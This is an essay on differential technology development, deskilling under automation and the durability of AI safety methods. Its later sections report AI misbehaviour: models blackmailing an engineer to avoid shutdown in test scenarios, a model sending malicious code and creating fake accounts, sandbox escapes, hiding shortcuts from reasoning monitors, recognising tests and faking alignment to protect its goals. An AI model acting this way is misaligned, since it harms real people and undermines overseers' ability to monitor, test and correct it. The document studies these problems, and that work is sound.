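If early choices can last, people might do more good by influencing them than by trying to speed up or slow down technology as a whole. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do. The paper also recommends substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk. For AI, a safety technology could be a reliable test for deception, a defensive technology could be software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them, and a substitute could be a narrow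 scientific model that does the work of a more dangerous general one.

The benefit comes from relative timing. Suppose a dangerous technology is four years away, a complete defence is seven years away, and each year with the technology but without the defence carries a 2% chance of disaster.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 | 5.9% |
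| Delay both by two years | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Halve the speed of both | Year 8 | Year 14 | 6 | 11.4% |
| Delay the danger and speed up the defence by one year each | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 | 2.0% |

In this example, slowing all research equally prolongs the exposure. A general slowdown in AI would help if safety researchers could keep working at full speed, or if governments used the extra time to prepare.

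It is often hard to tell whether research belongs to AI capabilities or AI safety. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems using people's judgements of which behaviour was better, partly to make AI follow human wishes. OpenAI later used the technique to help turn its language models into ChatGPT. The technique made models better behaved and also much easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success attracted enormous investment in more capable AI.

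Arthur suggested that governments could pay for the exploration of promising but less popular technologies. His model implies that the money would have the most effect early on, when officials also know least about what to support. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Funding several safety approaches at once would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong one, but each approach would get less money.

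### Would rivals build the same thing anyway?

A common objection is that restraint by one developer changes very little. Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities four months later. If a laboratory turned down a design that made models much better, a rival would probably adopt it soon.

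The objection is weaker where several designs work about equally well and the main benefit comes from everyone using the same one. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, much of the world might use that gauge today. Similarly, AI developers have the best chance of setting a lasting safety standard when the safer option performs nearly as well as the alternatives and they agree on it early.

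Governments and scientists have also held back some technologies that others wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine have them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them. In 1974 biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, and the work resumed under safety rules. The pause was an early example of differential technology development, because it gave scientists time to devise containment measures before the experiments became common.

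Other attempts to restrict a technology had less success. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Europe gave up much of the benefit of genetically modified crops by growing very few of them, but farmers in North and South America have grown them on a vast scale since the 1990s.

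Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent for restraining AI, because governments limited them despite their obvious military advantage. Inspectors can track the uranium and plutonium that bombs require, and they might be able to track advanced AI chips similarly. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, already has many paying customers, and a stolen copy of a model's weights can be used without building a new factory. A limit on one dangerous training method would be easier to defend against commercial pressure than a ban on better AI, if inspectors could tell which method a laboratory had used.

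## Human skill when AI does the work

A factory loses know-how when production stops, but automation can cause a similar loss while production continues, because people stop practising the work that machines take over. This is called deskilling, a term that also covers people who never learn a skill because a machine does the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in computer-controlled industrial plants. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to human operators, who mostly had to watch the system and take over when it failed.

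Watching a machine doesn't maintain the skill needed to take over from it. An experienced operator brings a process to a target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time were relying on what they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would never learn it.

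Even motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it made better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

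### Do experienced doctors get worse?

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI to help doctors find adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy, but it was active only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

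At the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't adjust for every other difference in the new patients, or for how busy the doctors had become. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which often happens when unusually good results are partly luck.

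The results with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they started using it, although randomised trials had shown AI raising detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

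A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-tested measure than counting those with adenomas.

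| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards, though the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any deskilling might fade once the AI is gone. That would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

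### Learning to code with an assistant

Novices have more to lose, because they haven't yet learned the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, or for the complete answer. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The group with AI didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

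The biggest difference was in debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Fixing the extra errors probably taught the group without AI a good deal. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the other group and sorted most of them by how they had used AI.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
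|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious. The trial also lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024. Later AI agents can do far more of a programmer's work without the programmer asking them to explain any of it, so the loss from delegating to them could easily be larger.

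AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, but people who had used the assistant to write text for them lost theirs. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

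Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found better evidence that hints matter at a Turkish high school, where they randomly assigned each class a kind of AI. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. Those whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers did about as well as the students without AI. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a lively class on the same material. So novices can learn well with AI, but the tools they use at work are usually designed to finish the job.

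### Fewer computer science students

A field can also lose skills because fewer people enter it. In autumn 2026, enrolment in American computer and information science programmes was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges, 12.3% lower at two-year colleges and 10.4% lower among graduate students (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Total college enrolment hardly changed, and more students chose health subjects.

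AI is a likely cause of the fall in computer science enrolment. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that companies are hiring fewer entry-level programmers as AI agents do more of their work. But the subject had also grown very fast, and MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a boom turning to bust. It reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 the next year. That 17% fall still left nearly twice as many students as a decade earlier. Enrolment also dropped steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000 and later passed its old peak.

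The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. These may explain some of the drop in graduate enrollment, but not why computing fell so much more than other subjects.

Psychology and music students are taking more computing classes, and Northwestern University's computer science department is trying to hire three more professors. But a short course on AI won't teach a music student to debug an operating system. The country has far too many programmers for the whole field to fall below Henrich's threshold, but a narrow speciality with a few hundred experts could be at risk.

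Entry-level jobs may matter more than degrees, because novices learn much of their tacit knowledge from experienced colleagues. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which companies that automate entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth by reducing this learning.

### How good advice can use up shared knowledge

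Acemoglu and colleagues also built a model of the knowledge that a community shares. To invest well, for example, people need general knowledge about bonds and shares, as well as knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will want the money. They usually learn both at once, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people. When AI gives people good advice about their own situation, they have less reason to study. They then contribute less to the general knowledge that everyone, including the AI, draws on, and what remains goes out of date as the world changes.

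A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if everyone makes sensible choices. Shared knowledge starts at 100, and a fifth of it goes out of date each year. If everyone studies, they add 20 a year, which keeps it at 100. The value of a person's decision is shared knowledge multiplied by the fraction of their own situation they understand. Studying takes effort equivalent to 20 units of that value and teaches people 60% of what they don't already know about their situation.

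Without AI, a person who studies makes a decision worth 60, or a net value of 40 after subtracting 20 for studying. An AI that supplies half of what they need to know about their situation raises the net value to 60, and they still have a reason to study. But if the AI supplies 80%, studying would add only 12 to the value of the decision, less than the 20 subtracted for it, so everyone stops studying.

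| Year | Shared knowledge with the 80% AI | Net benefit without AI | Net benefit with the 50% AI | Net benefit with the 80% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 | 60 | 51 |
| 5 | 41 | 40 | 60 | 33 |

The more accurate AI is the best choice in the first year but worse than no AI by the fifth. Nobody can fix this alone, because one person's studying hardly affects the shared total. Switching to the 50% AI in year 3 would be too late, because studying would then add only 19, slightly too little to be worthwhile. Withdrawing AI completely would make studying worthwhile again. For the same reason, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that governments ban this kind of AI until knowledge recovers, then permanently limit its accuracy, as the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains.

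Deliberately giving people worse advice, perhaps about their health, would be a very harmful policy to adopt on the basis of a model. In the model, shared knowledge collapses only if people study much less when AI improves. Professions with compulsory training would lose some of it but not all. Better ways to share what people learn would help in every version of the model, without making AI worse.

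Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older experts, who often maintain and pass on knowledge for its own sake. If even a few of them keep contributing, shared knowledge can't fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar result for AI that produces new knowledge, which AI now does in mathematics. But shared knowledge could still fall far below its current level.

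The evidence so far is thin. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25% fall in public contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, but doesn't think collapse is inevitable. The fall shows that programmers share less in one important place, but not that they know less or that AI now gives worse answers as a result.

### When a lost skill matters

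People lose many skills to machines and never miss them. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and most are slower at mental arithmetic than a shopkeeper was a century ago. This does little harm because calculators are almost never wrong and nearly everyone carries one in their phone. People can also catch a mistyped number with a rough estimate, which takes much less skill than working out the exact answer.

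The comparison with calculators fails when people have to check the machine's work and a rough estimate isn't enough. Programmers don't need to write code by hand if AI writes it better, but whoever approves the code has to notice when it is wrong. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial were weakest at noticing such errors. Software can do some of the checking, as when a program verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but someone still has to understand the subject well enough to know whether the AI proved the right thing. As AI does more of the research in AI laboratories, their staff could become like Bainbridge's operators, approving experiments that they could no longer design.

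It also fails when people may suddenly have to work without the machine. A clinic can postpone colonoscopies until its AI works again, but a pilot whose automation fails in flight still has to land the plane.

### How pilots keep their skills

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots held the nose too high until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude.

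American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but these can be in a simulator. Since 2019, airlines have also had to use simulators to train pilots to recover when the wings lose lift and to fly without reliable speed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, has encouraged more flying by hand on ordinary flights since 2013. But government auditors reported in 2016 that the agency didn't know how often pilots flew by hand.

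Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If those pilots are typical, simulator exercises with unexpected failures are more useful than rules requiring a minimum number of landings, which protect a skill that fades slowly.

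Even in a good simulator, instructors can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, along with short periods of manual control during each shift. Fatal accidents have become much rarer as cockpits have become more automated, so automation combined with regular practice is safer than the flying it replaced. Nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from the practice, because aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

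Airlines pay for simulator time because regulators won't let their pilots fly passengers without it. Programmers have no comparable requirement to debug without AI. If a company introduced one, its work would slow immediately, while the benefit might not appear for years.

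## Which safety methods survive from one AI model to the next

What AI safety researchers learn about one model holds under particular conditions, which may not exist in the next. A method can therefore stop working even if researchers remember everything they learned and keep all their skills. Airlines have an easier job because their aircraft hardly change, so they can repeat the same simulator exercises for years.

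Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, was no longer enough for the Claude 4 models in 2025. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations with users, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for conversation. But Claude 4 could also work as an agent, sending emails and running software by itself, and in fictional test scenarios it sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure mainly to how little of the training covered work as an agent.

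Companies also use evidence from older models to judge new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier Claude models, that the latest ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. This is reasonable if each model differs only slightly from the last. But the report acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger, which limits its case.

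### Reading what a model writes

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several laboratories and universities, calls the chance to read models' written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity." The method works partly because a language model can do only so many steps of calculation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier problems it usually writes out its plans too, though it doesn't need to.

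AI models' written reasoning was never a very reliable account of what influenced their answers. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Models now also have less need to write out their reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was also much better than earlier Claude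 models at solving problems this way.

Much of the work companies give agents takes a person far longer than 40 minutes, so models still have to write down much of their reasoning. But a harmful act may need very little thought. An agent could sabotage an experiment by changing a plus sign to a minus. AISI found that recent models evaded monitors more often than earlier ones, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

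Developers can also damage the habit by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

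Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also wanted developers to measure how readable each new model's reasoning is, and to consider the result when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. Both precautions would help preserve the habit, but they wouldn't stop models from getting better at solving problems silently, so a developer could follow all this advice and still lose the method.

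*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, warned that AI models could become harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Advances in AI capability are one cause of this partial reversal in AI safety.

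### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, makes good results less informative.

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test. A dangerous one fails 90% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does.

| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes one test | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
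|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 9.6% |

In the last row, the testers learn almost nothing from a pass. Running more tests helps if recognition is partly random, since a dangerous model with a 95% chance of recognising each test would pass 100 different tests only about 1% of the time. But if the model recognises every test of a certain kind, running more tests of that kind won't catch it.

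Rates of evaluation awareness were high in 2026. In 96% of episodes in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic used a stricter measure, checking the model's internal calculations for signs that it treated a situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

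Neither figure measures how much worse the model would behave outside a test. It could even behave better, since a model might break rules more freely when it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic published little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The complaint is fair, because the company has estimated the effect before.

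Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to show how a company can seem to have solved alignment when its model has merely recognised that it is being tested.

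In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Jan Leike draws a more optimistic conclusion from the company's next model, Opus 4.5. During training, Anthropic found that one set of data was causing a lot of evaluation awareness and removed that data. The finished model was less aware of being tested and behaved better in tests. If awareness had been the main reason for earlier good scores, reducing it should have made the scores worse. Leike concluded that awareness had only a minor effect compared with the real improvement in behavior. That seems right for Opus 4.5, but it is only one model, from a time when evaluation awareness was lower.

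Testers can make it harder for AI models to recognise a test by building it from records of real work. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, recommends this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He still expects models to recognise these tests eventually, because records of past work always differ from new work.

### Looking inside the model

If models write down less of their reasoning and recognise more tests, researchers will need methods that don't rely on written reasoning or on models being unaware of a test. One candidate is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that the company's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards finding misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

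Hubinger gives a reason to expect this approach to last. A more capable model can get better at behaving well in a test, but it isn't clear that it can get better at not thinking about the test while it does so. That thought should still leave a trace in the model's computations. This is plausible, but researchers have to know what the trace looks like, and they mostly learn that from cases where they already know what the model is doing.

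Interpretability tools also need rebuilding for each new model. A pattern of numbers inside one model that signals deception usually means nothing in another. Researchers can reuse the general technique, but they have to search for the pattern again, which requires access to the new model's weights. Outside researchers rarely get that access for the strongest models, and the developer's own researchers may have little time before a release.

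### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of repairing the fault in Claude 4. They put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
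|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training reduced misbehaviour by only a third, even though every example showed an AI declining a temptation very like those in the test. The advice conversations did far better with a tenth as much text, although in them a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of these conversations also mattered. Misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised its answers to match Anthropic's written account of how it should behave.

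The advice conversations also improved behaviour in a broader set of tests, where examples that closely resembled the blackmail test helped much less. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it hides a problem without fixing much of it. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5.

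Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with fiction. Models are trained on a lot of science fiction in which AI behaves badly, and they suspected that Claude fell back on it when its safety training didn't cover a situation. In one experiment, training Claude on a large collection of stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's principles cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail.

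Seven months later, the same company's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account (Lindsey). It wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over badly, so the two accounts agree more than they seem to. They disagree about how far the better kinds can be trusted, and Lindsey had the advantage of seeing newer models.

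Anthropic has used the better methods in every model since Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Its models had stopped blackmailing fictional engineers, but their later record was still uneven. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, with internet access on and some of its usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

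### Training that comes afterwards

Good behaviour also has to survive the rest of a model's training, most of which is now reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on small Claude models and found that the benefits of their documents lasted and behaviour kept improving. But they used only exercises designed to make models less harmful. A company that trains a model mainly to write software or win customers might get a worse result.

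In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had practised on, which is some of the best evidence that a safety method can carry over to a stronger model. However, Anthropic noted that nobody had tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

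Safety methods that work on one AI model may not work on the next. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined what reinforcement learning does when a company adds no safety training. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each copy that the grader of its work wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

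A model like this can look well aligned for as long as the grader rewards what users want. It would also tend to do well in tests, since tests are graded too. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning pushes models toward this behavior, but not that finished products behave this way, because the copies had no safety training. Safety training has to counteract that push, so a laboratory that doubles its reinforcement learning may need to do more safety training to keep its models as well aligned as before.

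Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its exercises rewarded cheating. Developers can preserve good behaviour by removing such rewards and checking the model throughout training. They also need safety exercises that keep up with the variety of the rest of the training. The researchers got faster improvement from some old safety exercises by adding descriptions of software tools that the model had no use for.

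### From 39% to 3%

Some safety measures have improved a great deal. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, or about 40-fold, according to the UK government's summary of AISI's first report on trends in advanced AI. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

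Claude's behaviour has also improved since Mythos 5. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment that limits what they can reach). Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security's November 2026 article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

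A thirteenfold fall within a few months is large enough to show that developers can quickly correct a fault once they have found it. It is unclear how much of the fall would appear outside the tests, because Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. When AISI repeated its July exercise, newer Claude models attacked less and mentioned tests more. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both probably contributed, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much each did.

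Small samples make rare faults hard to rule out. AISI's exercise had 43 runs, and a model that broke the rules in 3% of runs would have about a 27% chance of completing that many without breaking them.

The figure also leaves out how much people use the model and how much damage each failure does. If a company ran ten times as many agents and each violation did twice as much damage, total harm would be about 60% higher despite the thirteenfold fall. Similarly, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that across the field, more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

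### Is alignment getting easier?

Leike and Hubinger, who work at the same company, both thought that the models of late 2025 behaved fairly well. Both also think that the hard problem is supervising an AI whose work people can no longer understand, and that nobody has solved it. They disagree about how reassuring the progress so far is.

Leike was nervous in early 2025, when reinforcement learning was growing quickly and several new models cheated or lied. He became more optimistic because simple fixes worked. In automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, Anthropic's models improved markedly within six months, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

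He also thinks researchers can avoid the hardest version of the problem, which is aligning a superhuman AI themselves. They only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it, and that model can work out the rest. People could check it because it would be working at a human level in a subject they know well.

Hubinger supports using AI in this way but doubts that it removes the need for people to work on the hard problems now. The model that does the research must already be trustworthy, and making it trustworthy might require solving some of those problems first. If laboratories are racing one another, there may also be too little time to solve them at the end.

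Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for months. A model does better at these tasks if it acquires money and influence. With enough such training, it might come to pursue goals of its own consistently over long periods. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, to keep its developers from changing those goals. Once it behaved well for that reason, rewarding good results would no longer correct it. Hubinger had earlier put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20–25%, and in November 2025 he still considered it the most serious danger.

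On this view, the successes of 2025 are weak evidence, because developers hadn't yet done much training of that kind. The faults they fixed were also easy to see. For example, models that planned blackmail wrote out the plan in their reasoning.

Hubinger had estimated a 5–10% chance that simply making models bigger, before any reinforcement learning, would lead to catastrophic misalignment. He lowered this to 1–5% after models grew a great deal without any sign of such misalignment. So evidence can support optimism, though it doesn't yet cover the danger that concerns him most.

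The events of 2026 supported each side on different points. The quick improvement after Mythos 5 and the success of Chen and colleagues' agents fit Leike's belief that known faults are fixable. But his plan depends on people being able to follow what an automated researcher is doing, and AISI's results suggest that this is getting harder sooner than expected. Leike also reported that much effort in 2025 brought little progress on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, so they haven't shown that AI can help with faults those tests can't measure.

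A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, but a thousand automated researchers running on the same model may all make the same mistake. They would also make far too many small judgements in every piece of work for people to check. Laboratories could reduce this risk by having models from different companies review the research, although models trained on much the same text will miss some of the same mistakes.

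Of the remaining problems, Leike writes, "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done." Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that international coordination and a large investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%.

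## How organisations running dangerous systems stay careful or grow careless

AI safety methods work only if organisations keep using them when they cost money and nothing seems to be wrong. Companies that run ferries, chemical plants and spacecraft have had this problem for much longer than AI laboratories. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents for decades, concluded that several famous disasters happened because the organisations had been moving towards an accident for some time, not because unrelated mistakes happened to coincide.

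### Drifting towards an edge nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways of doing things to avoid overload. Both push the work towards the accident boundary, which is usually the only one people can't see.

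People are always trying small variations in how they work. If a shortcut saves effort and nothing bad happens, it becomes a habit, and the next shortcut starts from there. Having several layers of defence makes this drift harder to notice, because neglecting one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a plant gets into a dangerous situation ten times a year and has three independent defences, each of which works nine times out of ten. All three will fail together about once a century. If one defence stops working altogether, the plant will have an accident about once a decade, so its staff could still work for years without seeing one.

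| Defences still working | Average time between accidents | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 years | 99% |
| 2 | 10 years | 90% |
| 1 | 1 year | 35% |

A manager who saves money by neglecting one defence makes accidents ten times as likely, but will probably see nothing go wrong for at least six years.

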